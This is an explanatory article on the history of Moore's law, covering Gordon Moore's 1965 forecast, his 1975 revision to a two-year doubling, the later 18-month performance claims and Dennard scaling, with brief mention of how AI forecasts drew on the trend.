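# Moore's law, from the 1965 article to the 1975 revision, and the AI forecasts built on it

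## The 1965 article: why the cheapest chip would keep getting more complex

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on an integrated circuit doubles at a regular interval. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a set of electronic components made together on one piece of semiconductor. Gordon Moore, an American chemist who ran the research laboratories of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the first version in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, which appeared in the trade magazine Electronics on April 19, 1965. He predicted that the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip would double every year for at least ten years, from about 50 in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Later writers turned his count of components into a claim about computing power, and some used it to predict when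 human-level artificial intelligence would arrive.

The "cheapest" chip here is the one with the lowest manufacturing cost per component. Moore argued that at any given time a certain number of components per chip minimizes that cost, and that this number, the minimum-cost complexity, would keep rising. He was not forecasting the largest chip that anyone could build.

### Chips and their doubters

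In the early 1960s engineers still built most circuits by wiring separate parts together by hand on a board. The parts were transistors, which switch or amplify a current, plus resistors, capacitors and diodes. Moore counted each part as one component. In 1959 Jean Hoerni of Fairchild invented the planar transistor, which lies flat in the surface of the silicon instead of standing on a raised plateau. His colleague Robert Noyce then showed that a manufacturer could coat flat transistors with insulating oxide and lay aluminum wiring on top, making a whole circuit in one solid block. Fairchild announced its first such chip, with four transistors, in 1961, and by 1965 it was preparing one with about 64 components, as the lithography engineer Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015).

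Outside NASA and the military, hardly anyone bought chips, which cost a good deal more than the same circuits built from separate parts. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Moore wrote that customers also objected because they could no longer measure each transistor and resistor to check its reliability, only the finished device, and because the device performed worse than a circuit of separate parts. Professional pride also played some part. In a 1995 speech, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore recalled that many customers wanted to design their own circuits and thought the semiconductor industry should supply the transistors and leave the design to them.

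The most serious objection concerned yield, the share of manufactured devices that work. At the time, only 10 to 20 percent of manufactured transistors worked. Critics assumed that a chip with eight transistors would work only if all eight did. Using the 20 percent figure, they raised 0.2 to the eighth power and got about one working chip in 390,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the eight transistors fail independently. Mack explains that they don't, because many defects land at random on the silicon and a single one can ruin two neighboring transistors. The risk to two adjacent transistors is therefore about the same as the risk to one alone, and chips with eight transistors worked about as often as transistors made singly.

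Moore was well placed to know this. He and seven other engineers had walked out of William Shockley's transistor company and founded Fairchild in 1957, as the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) recounts, and he had directed the firm's research since 1959. Before the article, he wrote a 19-page internal paper, *The future of integrated electronics*, hoping to encourage Fairchild's customers to use the most advanced chips in their new computers, according to the museum curator David Laws in *Moore's Law@50* (2015). Electronics was meanwhile asking a handful of experts to look ahead for its 35th anniversary issue. It asked Moore to cover the next ten years of semiconductor components, and an edited version of the internal paper became his contribution. Forty years later, in a conversation that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed, Moore told an audience that the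 one idea he had wanted to get across was that chips, which only the military could then afford, were going to be the way to make electronics cheap.

### Why there is a cheapest chip

Manufacturers print many copies of an integrated circuit on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, then cut the wafer into dice that each carry one copy. They discard the dice that fail a test and package the rest.

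Processing the silicon for a very simple chip and packaging it costs about the same whether the chip carries two components or four, so doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But each extra component can fail, and it takes up more silicon for a defect to land on. The yield, or share of chips that work, therefore falls, and the price of the working chips has to cover the cost of the defective ones. Past a certain number of components, this loss outweighs the saving, and the cost per component goes back up.

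A toy model makes the trade-off easier to see. (The formula is an illustration and does not come from Moore.) Suppose that every chip costs C to make, whether or not it works, and that a chip with n components works with probability exp(−n/m). The number m measures how good the manufacturing process is: the higher it is, the more components fit on a chip before yield collapses. On average, one working chip then costs C·exp(n/m), and each of its components costs

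C·exp(n/m) / n

The logarithm of this expression has the derivative 1/m − 1/n, which is zero when n = m, so the cost per component is lowest on a chip with exactly m components. When m is 50, a component costs about 0.12C on a chip with 10 components, 0.054C on a chip with 50 and 0.27C on a chip with 200. If engineers improve the process until m reaches 100, the lowest cost per component occurs at 100 components and is half what it was before. Moore described the same pattern in 1965, with the minimum cost per component moving toward more complex chips while the whole cost curve fell.

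The exponential is a fair approximation to what chip makers saw. Marcian "Ted" Hoff, an engineer who joined Intel in 1968, the year Moore co-founded it, remembers Moore's yield charts in *Notes on Moore's Law* (2016). Doubling the area of a chip came close to squaring its yield, which is how exp(−n/m) behaves when n doubles. In Hoff's example, a wafer holds 200 chips with a yield of 10 percent, which gives 20 good ones. Double the area, and the wafer holds fewer than 100 chips with a yield near 1 percent, or about one good chip. Twice the circuitry has then cost about twenty times as much. (Mack's point about neighboring transistors still holds at the scale of a few components. Over larger areas the separate defects add up.)

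The model overstates the cost of big chips because it includes packages for failed dice. Manufacturers tested the dice before packaging them, so they did not pay for those packages. Correcting this moves the minimum to a somewhat larger chip but does not remove it.

Moore's numbers came from estimated cost curves for different years. In 1962, the cost per component was lowest on chips with about ten components, and in 1965 on chips with 50. For 1970, Moore expected about 1,000, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. The forecast implied that the best-value chip of 1970 would have twenty times as many components as that of 1965 but cost only about twice as much.

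### The line from one to 65,000

The 65,000 came from a second argument. Moore plotted the number of components per device against the year, on a scale where each step up meant a doubling. His first point was Fairchild's planar transistor of 1959, counted as one component. The next points were several chips from the company's Micrologic family, and the last was a device with about 60 components, still in the laboratory. The points fell close to a straight line that rose one doubling per year, and Moore extended it ten years, to 1975. Sixteen doublings from one component in 1959 give 65,536.

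The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), points out that the article switches here from estimated costs to existing chips and simply presents those chips as the minimum-cost ones. Moore explained in the 1995 speech that he made the switch because costs rise so steeply beyond the minimum that the most complex chip on sale at any time should not be much more complex than the minimum-cost one. The toy model partly supports this, since a chip with four times the ideal number of components costs five times as much per component. But a chip with a quarter of the ideal number costs less than twice as much per component, so an existing chip could have far fewer components than the ideal without causing large losses.

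The two arguments also give different rates of growth. The number of components doubles each year along the line, but going from 10 to 50 in three years means multiplying by about 1.7 each year, and going from 50 to 1,000 in five years means multiplying by about 1.8.

| Year | Minimum-cost components, from the cost curves | Line that doubles yearly from 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | about 10 | 8 |
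| 1965 | 50 | 64 |
| 1970 | about 1,000 (forecast) | 2,048 |
| 1975 | about 20,000, if the 1965–1970 rate continued | 65,536 |

Moore wrote "roughly a factor of two per year", and "roughly" can cover the gap over three or five years, but by 1975 the gap is more than threefold. The famous number therefore depends on the line, which was based on very little data. Laws counts five points, all from one company, and the first was not an integrated circuit. Moore himself identified it as the planar transistor, although Tuomi takes it to be the 1959 chip of Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments. Moore included the transistor because it was the starting point for the technology, which is reasonable, but this also fixed the bottom end of the line at a convenient place. The industry did come fairly close to the forecast in 1975, though five points could hardly have guaranteed that.

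### Area, yield and heat

Moore then asked whether anyone could physically build a chip with 65,000 components.

Moore first argued that 65,000 components could fit on a wafer without smaller transistors. Manufacturers were already precise enough to place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart. That makes 500 to the inch and 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 components need about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers were usually an inch or more across, which left enough room. The calculation assumes that wiring wastes no space between components. Moore supported this assumption by pointing to work already under way on stacking several layers of metal with insulation between them. Manufacturers could reach this density with ordinary optical printing, without the electron beams that researchers were studying for finer work.

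It did need an enormous improvement in yield. A die of a quarter of a square inch would take up about a third of a one-inch wafer, which makes a defect somewhere on it much more likely. If m in the toy model had stayed at 50, a chip with 65,000 components would have worked with probability exp(−1300), which is effectively zero. Moore argued that nothing fundamental prevented a yield of 100 percent. Thermodynamics limits the yield of many chemical reactions but not of chip making, and he thought that "only the engineering effort is needed." Packaging cost so much more than the silicon that companies had little reason to push yields higher just then. Earlier, when yields were extremely low, companies had raised them until ordinary chips had yields about as high as those of single transistors. This is a good argument that high yields were possible, but a much weaker one that they would come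 by 1975, as his forecast required.

Heat was the remaining concern. Moore expected that a fast computer of the day would glow if it were shrunk to the volume of its components alone. A chip avoids this because it is flat, so every source of heat is close to a surface that can be cooled. Most of the power also goes into charging wires and other capacitances, and a small circuit has less capacitance to charge. Smaller dimensions would also allow a chip to run faster at the same power per unit area, a relation that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in detail in 1974.

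### What Moore left open

The article is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Moore was certain only about the short term. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason why it should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years. The 1,000-component chip of 1970 depended on someone being able to produce it "in moderate quantities". He also allowed that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller chips, packaged separately and wired together. He later said repeatedly that he had never expected the extrapolation to be precise.

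That remark about quantities concerns the weakest part of Moore's economic argument. Designing a complicated chip costs money, and the cost per component stays low only if the maker can spread the design cost over many copies or find a cheaper way to design. Moore discussed this problem in one paragraph, but Tuomi objects that the forecast still treats design and factory investment as negligible and demand as infinite. Moore's later recollections partly support this objection. He told the 2005 audience that around 1968 companies could build much more complex chips than made sense, because a big chip tended to be so specialized that each computer used only one, and the whole industry built about 10,000 computers a year.

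Moore expected computers to become more powerful and foresaw home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable telephones. But he did not predict how quickly computers would get faster, and he did not discuss machine intelligence. A chart in Electronics World's *Microelectronics* (1963) had already compared circuits with the human brain. It traced the density of circuits from vacuum tubes through the microcircuits of the day and into the future, with the density of the brain at the top.

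### Who saw it earlier

Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist who later invented the mouse, had studied what happens to electronic devices as they shrink. He joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1957 and, after a couple of years there, "got interested in that scaling effect", he said in the Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart* (1987). Moore heard him lecture on the subject, possibly in 1960, according to the New York Times article *It's Moore's Law, but Another Had the Idea First* (2005). The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Engelbart's Law* credits him with predicting that digital technology would become ever smaller and more affordable, and says "he actually did the math". It quotes no doubling time, however, so it is clearer evidence that he anticipated the direction of the trend than that he anticipated its speed.

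People in the industry were also forecasting chip complexity. At a 1964 conference in New York, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer within about ten years. (A logic gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation.) Moore, whose own laboratory was struggling to make a handful, thought this ridiculous. On the same panel, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to make 750 million gates a year, and C. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore later enjoyed combining the three forecasts, which implied that the whole industry would need 3,000 wafers a year at a total cost of $30,000. Moore had found Haggerty the most perceptive of the three, but Haggerty's forecast proved the furthest off because he had badly underestimated demand.

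The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* notes that Knowles had also published an explanation of the cost curve before Moore's article appeared. He derived the curve from a yield curve and the cost per component at perfect yield. Tuomi writes that many people in the field already knew about the regular doubling, and suggests that Moore's original contribution was to combine the economics with the technology. Given Knowles's earlier work, even that may give Moore a little too much credit. Moore added the forecast that the number of components per chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975.

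## The 1975 revision: where the growth came from and why it would slow

Moore's ten-year forecast ended in 1975, and the most complex chips had stayed close to his line. That year Moore, now at Intel, gave a talk at the International Electron Devices Meeting, *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). This time he worked out what had produced the growth. He concluded that one source was nearly used up, and that by about 1980 the number of components per chip would be doubling every two years instead of every year.

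### Three sources of growth

Moore compared the planar transistor of 1959 with a new memory chip that held 16,384 bits. Doubling every year for the sixteen years between them would give about 65,000-fold growth, and he looked for the factors that multiply to this number.

Part of the growth in components per chip came from larger dies. The 1975 chip had about 20 times the area of the first transistor. Finer lines also contributed. The first integrated circuits, in 1961, had lines about 25 micrometers wide, and the 1975 chip had lines of 5 micrometers. If the lines and the gaps between them both shrink to a fifth of their width, a component takes up a twenty-fifth of the area. Moore fitted a trend to several chips and estimated that finer lines had increased density about 32-fold over the whole period.

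Twenty times 32 is 640, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore credited this to "circuit and device cleverness". Wiring and the structures that electrically isolate components had taken up much of the surface of early chips. Designers squeezed out this space and made the components about as small as the line width allowed.

Since the three factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is to count how many doublings each one supplied.

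| Source | Growth, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Share | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dice | 20 times | 4.3 | 27% | 3.7 |
| Finer lines | 32 times | 5.0 | 31% | 3.2 |
| Cleverness | about 100 times | 6.6 | 42% | 2.4 |
| Dice and lines together | 640 times | 9.3 | 58% | 1.7 |
| All three | about 65,000 times | 16 | 100% | 1.0 |

Cleverness had therefore contributed more than larger dice or finer lines alone, as Moore pointed out, but less than the two combined.

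Cleverness is whatever growth remains after the other two factors, so its share depends on how Moore estimated them. He left the 1959 transistor out of the trend for finer lines because its lines were much coarser than they had to be. Moore, who had designed that transistor, gave its dimensions in the 1995 speech *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* as a metal line three thousandths of an inch wide with gaps of five thousandths, an average of about 100 micrometers. If the trend ran from there to 5 micrometers, finer lines would account for a factor of about 400, and cleverness for only about 8. Much of the "cleverness" thus consisted of no longer making lines and gaps as wide as the first transistor's. This matters little for the forecast, which depended on how fast lines had been shrinking on actual integrated circuits.

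### Why cleverness was running out

The 16,384-bit chip was a charge-coupled device, or CCD. A CCD memory stores each bit as a small packet of electric charge beneath an electrode. Changing the voltages on the electrodes moves every packet one place along the row, and the bits come out at the end one after another. The cells inside the array need no electrical contacts of their own, so the electrodes can sit as close together as the manufacturing process permits. Reading a particular bit takes longer because it must first move to the end of the row. Intel sold the chip as a replacement for magnetic disks and drums, which are much slower still (Howard Kornstein of Intel, in *The CCD Memory in Microcomputer Systems*).

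A chip like this has almost no idle area left to remove. Moore doubted that tighter packing could add even a factor of four, and he expected such a gain only in memories that move data serially. He set a factor of four, or two doublings, as the limit for all further gains from cleverness, which had contributed more than six doublings in the previous sixteen years.

He saw no such limit for dice or lines. If dice kept growing at the same rate, the largest would measure about 0.3 inches on a side by 1980, which was reasonable on the three-inch wafers then in use. Manufacturers would have to keep reducing the number of defects, but Moore thought they could do so for as long as it was profitable. Lines could shrink to a micrometer or less before running into any basic problem. Shrinking them from 5 micrometers to 1 would increase density another 25-fold.

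Without further gains from cleverness, larger dice and finer lines would double the number of components every 1.7 years, but Moore predicted a doubling every two years. He explained in the 1995 speech that dice and lines had contributed "more like 60 percent" of the progress, and that he had rounded this down to half because he did not think the data were good enough for the finer figure. Halving the earlier rate of one doubling a year gave one every two years. Over a decade, doubling every 1.7 years multiplies the count by nearly 60, compared with 32 for doubling every two years.

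Moore expected growth to slow over the next few years and reach the new rate by the end of the decade. His own limits allow for this delay. Between 1975 and 1980, larger dice and finer lines would supply 2.9 doublings, and the last factor of four from cleverness would supply two more, for a total of 4.9 in five years, almost exactly the old rate.

(The Computer History Museum's *1965* web page attributes the slower forecast partly to newer data with more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories. Moore's talk does not give this reason, and its argument for a slowdown relies on a memory chip.)

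### The CCD memories that Intel never sold

In 2006, Moore gave a simpler explanation for the delay: "I knew too much." In 1975 he knew that Intel had a 64-kilobit CCD memory almost ready to announce and was working on a 256-kilobit one. Each would have held four times as much as the one before, enough to keep the industry on its old trend for a few more years.

Others in the industry had similar hopes. Gilbert Amelio of Fairchild predicted that CCD memories would soon cost about a quarter as much per bit as ordinary memory chips (Amelio, in *Device Design for CCD Digital Memory*). He thought that by 1980 manufacturers would be shipping more bits of CCD memory than of any other semiconductor memory.

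Then Intel ran into soft errors, in which a stored bit changes at random although nothing on the chip is broken. According to Rauch's *Terrestrial radiation induced soft errors in integrated circuits*, they appeared in a 4-kilobit DRAM (dynamic random access memory) chip that Intel had introduced in 1974. A DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. In 1978 Intel's May and Woods showed that alpha particles from traces of uranium and thorium in the lid of the ceramic package caused the errors. An alpha particle frees electrons as it passes through silicon, and these can wipe out the charge that represents a bit.

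CCDs were especially vulnerable because a single particle could destroy several bits. Moore noted that the same sensitivity makes CCDs good image sensors. Intel used its CCDs to study the problem and test remedies for DRAMs, but it never sold another CCD memory after the first. According to Tuomi, that first one stayed in production for only a few months.

Other manufacturers did sell larger CCD memories. An April 1978 survey by D. Toombs of Texas Instruments, in *Solid state*, listed 64-kilobit CCD memories among the products available. Later that year, *Digital Charge-Coupled Device (CCD) Memories For Signal-Processing Applications* (Cheek, Eversales and colleagues, 1978) described Texas Instruments' own. So radiation did not keep every large CCD memory off the market, though the technology did fail commercially (Computer History Museum, *1977*). Price was probably one reason. Amelio had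 calculated that a CCD memory would need to be two to four times cheaper than ordinary memory to be worth using. In 1979 Intel introduced a 64-kilobit DRAM, which matched the capacity of the CCDs and gave faster access to any particular bit.

### The forecast for 1985

In the 1995 speech Moore said that without the CCDs the slope had changed at once. Memory chips fit this account fairly well. By his way of counting, a CCD memory has two components per bit, so the 16-kilobit chip of 1975 had about 32,000 components. A DRAM also has two per bit, a transistor and a capacitor, so the 64-kilobit chip of 1979 had about 131,000, not counting its control circuits. That is two doublings in four years, while the old rate of one doubling a year would have given more than 500,000.

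"At once" may still be a little too strong. If the 64-kilobit CCDs count, the industry had managed those two doublings by April 1978 at the latest. But in January 1979, Moore himself still expected the slope to change "at about the present time", as he said in a talk at Caltech, *Are We Really Ready for VLSI²?* (1979). (VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration.) His chart for that talk had a category for bubble memories, which store bits as small magnetized areas in a thin film, while the 1995 chart used only DRAMs and microprocessors.

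The 1975 talk also contained a prediction that is easier to check, that there would be chips with several million components within ten years. What Moore's reasoning implied for 1985 depends on where the curve starts and when it bends:

| Assumption | Components in 1985 |
|---|---|
| 65,536 in 1975, doubling yearly until 1980, then every two years | 12 million |
| 32,768 in 1975, doubling yearly until 1980, then every two years | 5.9 million |
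| 32,768 in 1975, doubling every 1.7 years from the start | 1.9 million |
| 32,768 in 1975, doubling every two years from the start | 1.0 million |

According to Ziegler, in *Trends in Electronic Reliability*, a 256-kilobit DRAM was typical of about 1985. It had a little over half a million components, and a one-megabit DRAM had just over two million. Ziegler dates the one-megabit chip's introduction to 1989, but it was already in Texas Instruments' *MOS Memory Data Book* (1986). Intel had also developed one during the industry's mid-decade slump, then left the DRAM business because producing it would have required about $400 million in new facilities. Microprocessors were further behind. The Intel 80386, which *Reverse engineering RAM storage in early Texas Instruments calculator chips* (2020) dates to 1985, had 275,000 transistors by Tuomi's figures.

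So "several million" was too high, though the one-megabit chip came within a small factor of it about a year later. Moore's calculation was more accurate than his forecast. In 1995 he showed the line he "should have said", which starts at 32,000 components in 1975 and immediately rises at the combined rate of larger dice and finer lines. That line, the third row of the table, falls between the 256-kilobit and one-megabit chips.

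The faster line also held up over twenty years. It gives roughly 105 million components for 1995, while doubling every two years gives 34 million. The 64-megabit DRAM that Moore expected that year had about 67 million transistors, or 134 million components with the capacitors, and both figures are proportionally closer to the faster line. He reported that line widths had kept shrinking at almost exactly their old rate, while die sizes had grown slightly more slowly than before.

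### Did the 1965 forecast come true?

Counting the components makes the 1965 forecast look less accurate than it did in 1975. Tuomi points out that Moore's chart shows the CCD memory at about 32,000 components, while Moore's breakdown of the growth treats it as having about 64,000. Tuomi calls this a "logical hat-trick". It seems less devious than that, because Moore did say that the 65,000-fold increase was what "the annual doubling law" implied, but he should have explained that the chip had only half the components the law predicted.

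With the correct count, there were nine doublings between 1965 and 1975 instead of ten, which is still a very good result for a line drawn through five early points. The correction also halves the cleverness factor to about 50, or 5.7 of the 15 doublings. It does not change the figures for die size and line width, so it does not weaken the forecast of a slowdown. The combined share of those two factors rises to 62 percent, close to the figure Moore gave in 1995.

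Tuomi's other objection is more serious. The 1965 forecast was about the minimum-cost chip, but in 1975 Moore plotted the most complex chips on the market. A memory that Intel soon dropped is poor evidence about the minimum-cost chip. The 16-kilobit DRAMs are better evidence, since they had about as many components and appeared at nearly the same time. Tuomi dates Intel's to 1975, and the Computer History Museum dates Mostek's to 1976. But chips are rarely at their cheapest when new. Based on the number shipped, Tuomi suggests that 16-kilobit DRAMs perhaps belong in 1983, which would make even the 32,000 components eight years late.

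That is probably too harsh. Shipments depend on what computer makers need as well as on manufacturing cost, and by 1983 the 64-kilobit chip may well have been cheaper per bit. A cost curve for 1975, like the ones in the 1965 article, would settle the question, but Moore's talk did not include one. The evidence supports the claim that someone could buy a chip with half the predicted number of components in about the predicted year, but it does not establish that this was the cheapest way to buy components.

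By 1979, Moore was open about the change. He called the curve an "envelope" and said most new chips fell well below it. Few of Intel's products from 1977 and 1978 came close to the curve, and by Tuomi's reading some were a thousand times simpler than that limit.

Moore's charts also show no chips between 1965 and 1968, so the smooth line across those years has no data behind it. In the 1979 talk he explained that the industry had been unable to think of products that were both complex enough to approach the limit and useful enough to sell. One obstacle was that more complex circuits needed more outside connections than packages could provide. Another was that big chips were very specialized. Moore remembered discussing how to design and test several hundred new types a week, with perhaps 10 to 100 copies of each.

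Calculators and memory helped the industry get around these problems. A calculator needed only about four chips, and it sold in large enough numbers to pay for designing them. Memory was useful in almost any computer, and circuits on the chip selected the right cell, which kept the number of connections low. Moore said manufacturers had circumvented the original problems without necessarily solving them.

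This explanation for the missing chips is believable, but it means that the line for those years can at most represent what factories were capable of making. A chart that leaves out the simpler chips cannot show that complexity grew steadily. The total growth from 1959 to 1975 is unaffected, because it depends on the chips at either end.

It is unclear how much Moore was predicting and how much he was reporting what he had seen in the laboratory. The last point on his 1965 chart was an unreleased Fairchild device, and in 1975 he knew Intel's plans. Some of this knowledge clearly helped, since he had watched designers use up the idle area on a chip and was well placed to see that the rate would fall. But his knowledge of the unreleased CCDs also led him to put the change five years too late. Moore thought the forecast would have been much more accurate if he had started the new slope in 1975.

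By 1979 Moore was more worried about design than about manufacturing. The number of person-months needed to define, design and lay out a complex chip was doubling every two and two-thirds years. Assuming that the cost of each person-month also rose 10 percent a year, the total cost of design doubled about every two years, as fast as the number of components. The design cost per component therefore stayed the same while the manufacturing cost per component kept falling, so design was becoming the larger expense.

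Memory chips could avoid this problem because the same design sold in huge numbers. Moore said he hadn't "the slightest idea" how to take advantage of VLSI beyond memory. Manufacturers could already make chips two or three times as complex as their microprocessors, but they still had to work out what those chips should do.

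## How a count of components became a claim about computing power

Moore credited the name "Moore's law" to Carver Mead, a Caltech professor who used it within about a year of the 1975 talk. Courtland writes in *Q&A* that Mead did some of the earliest work on how small transistors could get. In 1977, Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, brought the law to a wider audience with articles in *Science* and *Scientific American*.

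Noyce reused Moore's 1975 graph without adding newer chips. Moore had labeled it a count for "complex integrated circuits", meaning chips near the limit of what manufacturers could produce. In Science, Noyce labeled it "circuit complexity versus time of introduction", which readers could easily take to mean chips in general. He also kept the smooth line across the 1965 to 1968 gap in Moore's data. It is hard to prove that Noyce's articles created the popular version of the law, but by 1981 other writers had widely copied his graphs.

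The quantity that was supposed to double also changed. In the early 1980s, people in the industry mostly applied the law to memory chips. Tuomi describes how other writers then applied an 18-month doubling to the number of transistors, by the early 1990s to the power of microprocessors, and later in that decade to the computing power that a fixed sum buys. The introduction to Scientific American's 1997 interview *Gordon E. Moore* went from the number of devices to computing power in a parenthesis, describing a growing number of devices on a chip "(and hence the potential power of a computer)".

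In 2002 even Intel's website wrongly claimed that Moore's original paper had predicted a doubling every 18 months. At an Intel event, the host joked that Moore had chosen the number after catching 18 fish, according to the company's *Keynote Transcript*. Moore's answer, which Tuomi quotes, was "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." The figure still appears in teaching material such as Chemeketa Community College's *Moore's Law*, which applies it to overall processing power.

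### Where the 18 months came from

The number came from a calculation that starts with Dennard scaling, a relation Dennard's group worked out in 1974. It describes what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor.

| Quantity | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | k² times as many | each one is k times shorter and k times narrower |
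| Switching time | k times shorter | the charge to be moved falls by k², the current that moves it only by k |
| Energy per switch | k³ times less | capacitance falls by k, and the square of the voltage by k² |
| Power per transistor | k² times less | each switch takes k³ times less energy but happens k times as often |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | there are k² times as many transistors, each using k² times less power |

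As transistors shrank, they also became faster, and the chip ran no hotter. David House, an Intel executive, combined this gain in speed with Moore's two-year doubling of the number of transistors and predicted that performance would double every 18 months. At that rate, performance grows by a factor of 2^(24/18), or 2.52, in two years. Doubling the number of transistors accounts for a factor of 2, so each transistor has to become about 26 percent faster over the same period.

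If the whole doubling came from smaller transistors, k would be √2 and the gain in speed would be 41 percent. But Moore expected part of the growth to come from larger dice, which do nothing for speed. At the rate he measured in 1975, finer lines doubled density every 3.2 years. Over two years that makes k about 1.24, for a gain of 24 percent, very close to the figure House needed. (This check is an illustration and does not come from House.)

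Tuomi doubts that House's calculation can explain the 18-month figure, because people were already using it in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. His own data weaken this objection, because they show that the average clock speed of desktop computers grew about fourfold in their first decade, more than the factor of 3.2 that the calculation needs.

A bigger problem is the assumption that twice as many transistors do twice as much work. Transistors that store data do no calculating, and designers may not find a good use for extra transistors. Clock speed is also an unreliable guide to performance. Intel's 8088 took about 12 clock cycles to carry out one instruction, while processors around 2000 could carry out three or more per cycle.

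The choice between a doubling time of 18 months and one of 24 months greatly affects long forecasts. Over 30 years, doubling every 18 months gives 20 doublings, or growth of about a million times. Doubling every 24 months gives 15 doublings, or growth of about 33,000 times, so the first forecast is 32 times higher.

### Three quantities with one name

Transistors per chip, processor speed and price-performance (the computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys) can all grow exponentially but at different rates. Tuomi tested each against the historical record.

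He fitted trends to the transistor counts of Intel's processors. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Growth appears to have slowed steadily, falling short of the two-year rule after the first decade.

The first and last chips in Tuomi's data give a different impression. Intel's 4004 had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. The count doubled 14.2 times in 29 years, or once every 24.5 months. Doubling every 18 months would have produced a chip with about 1.5 billion transistors by 2000. He included every model in his trends, and many models shared a design, which probably explains some of the slow growth within each period.

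The later chips also caught up partly by carrying more memory, which packs more tightly than the circuits that calculate. A 300-megahertz Celeron from June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors. A version Intel released a couple of months later, with memory added to the same die, had 19 million. The added transistors belong in Moore's count, but nobody should expect them to make the chip calculate two and a half times as fast.

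Memory chips followed a steadier trend. Across 43 DRAMs from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimeter doubled about every 26 months. The chips also grew larger, so the number of transistors per chip must have doubled somewhat faster.

Speed grew more slowly. Intel's ratings in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, rose about tenfold in ten years, and hardly rose for three and a half years after 1982. MIPS is a crude measure, because an instruction that handles one bit counts as much as one that handles 32. Still, the ratings don't support the claim that processor speed doubled every 18 months.

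Prices are harder to measure, because a new computer differs from last year's in many ways. Economists estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as more memory or a faster processor, and work out how much the price would have fallen if the features had stayed the same. Tuomi reports such estimates for desktop computers, which the table converts into halving times.

| Quantity | Period | Time to double (or for the price to halve) |
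|---|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel processors | 1971–2000 | 24.5 months |
| Transistor density of DRAMs | late 1970s to mid-1990s | 26 months |
| MIPS of Intel processors | 1971 to early 1990s | somewhat over 36 months |
| Adjusted desktop prices, falling 18% a year | 1976–1989 | 42 months |
| Adjusted desktop prices, falling 34% a year | 1989–1994 | 20 months |
| Adjusted desktop prices, falling 41% a year | 1994–1999 | 16 months |

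Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had based AI forecasts on the growth of computing, replied to Tuomi in 2003. He defended the claim that price-performance grows exponentially. Tuomi's transistor counts and MIPS ratings barely affect that claim, since cheaper manufacturing can improve a computer's price-performance even when its processor is no more complex.

The price data help Kurzweil more than Tuomi acknowledged. Tuomi wrote that prices would halve in 45 months if they fell 20 percent a year, and in 32 months if they fell 30 percent. He seems to have treated a 20 percent fall in price as a 20 percent gain in what a dollar buys, but when the price of something falls from a dollar to 80 cents, a dollar buys 25 percent more of it. The correct halving times are 37 and 23 months. By the late 1990s, adjusted desktop prices were falling faster than even the 18-month version of Moore's law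 requires.

Those late figures are uncertain, however. Tuomi also cites an estimate of only 17 percent a year for 1995 to 2000, which would mean halving in about 45 months. The price data support Kurzweil's general claim that computing became exponentially cheaper over several decades, but the rate varied a great deal. Tuomi was right that nobody had shown a constant 18-month doubling and that Moore had never predicted one.

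### Did the law drive the industry?

Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) calls the law "a guiding principle for the semiconductor industry". Others go further and call it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies expect their rivals to keep up with the law and plan their own products to match it, and the results then confirm it. Tuomi rejects this. He attributes the growth to unusual economic conditions, in which technical supply ran ahead of what users needed, and thinks people fitted the law to the results afterward.

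For the 1970s, Tuomi's view is more convincing. Moore later doubted that anybody had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. Competition became a stronger force at the end of that decade, when Japanese companies entered the memory market. American manufacturers tried to use their 64-kilobit DRAMs to introduce techniques they would need for the 256-kilobit generation, and unexpected problems delayed them. Japanese manufacturers improved their existing 16-kilobit designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier.

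Being late with a new memory chip was expensive. The first companies to sell one could produce it in large numbers and cut their costs, so latecomers had to match falling prices while their own costs were still high. When a few American companies dominated the market, a delay they shared could hold back a whole generation of chips, but this was no longer true once they had Japanese competitors. These pressures would have forced companies to keep pace with each other even if no one had named a law after Moore.

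The idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy is more plausible from the 1990s, when the industry began to publish joint roadmaps. A company that makes lithography machines has to know years in advance how fine its customers' lines will be, and a shared schedule makes it safer to invest. But Tuomi points out that the 2001 international roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months while basing its near-term processor forecasts on a doubling every three years. The law probably helped companies coordinate, but it did not determine how fast they could advance. Progress slowed after 2010 even though they all still knew the target.

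### After Dennard scaling

Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows steeply if designers reduce the voltage at which the transistor turns on. If the operating voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of k, instead of k³. Switching k times as often leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so k² times as many transistors in the same area produce k² times as much heat.

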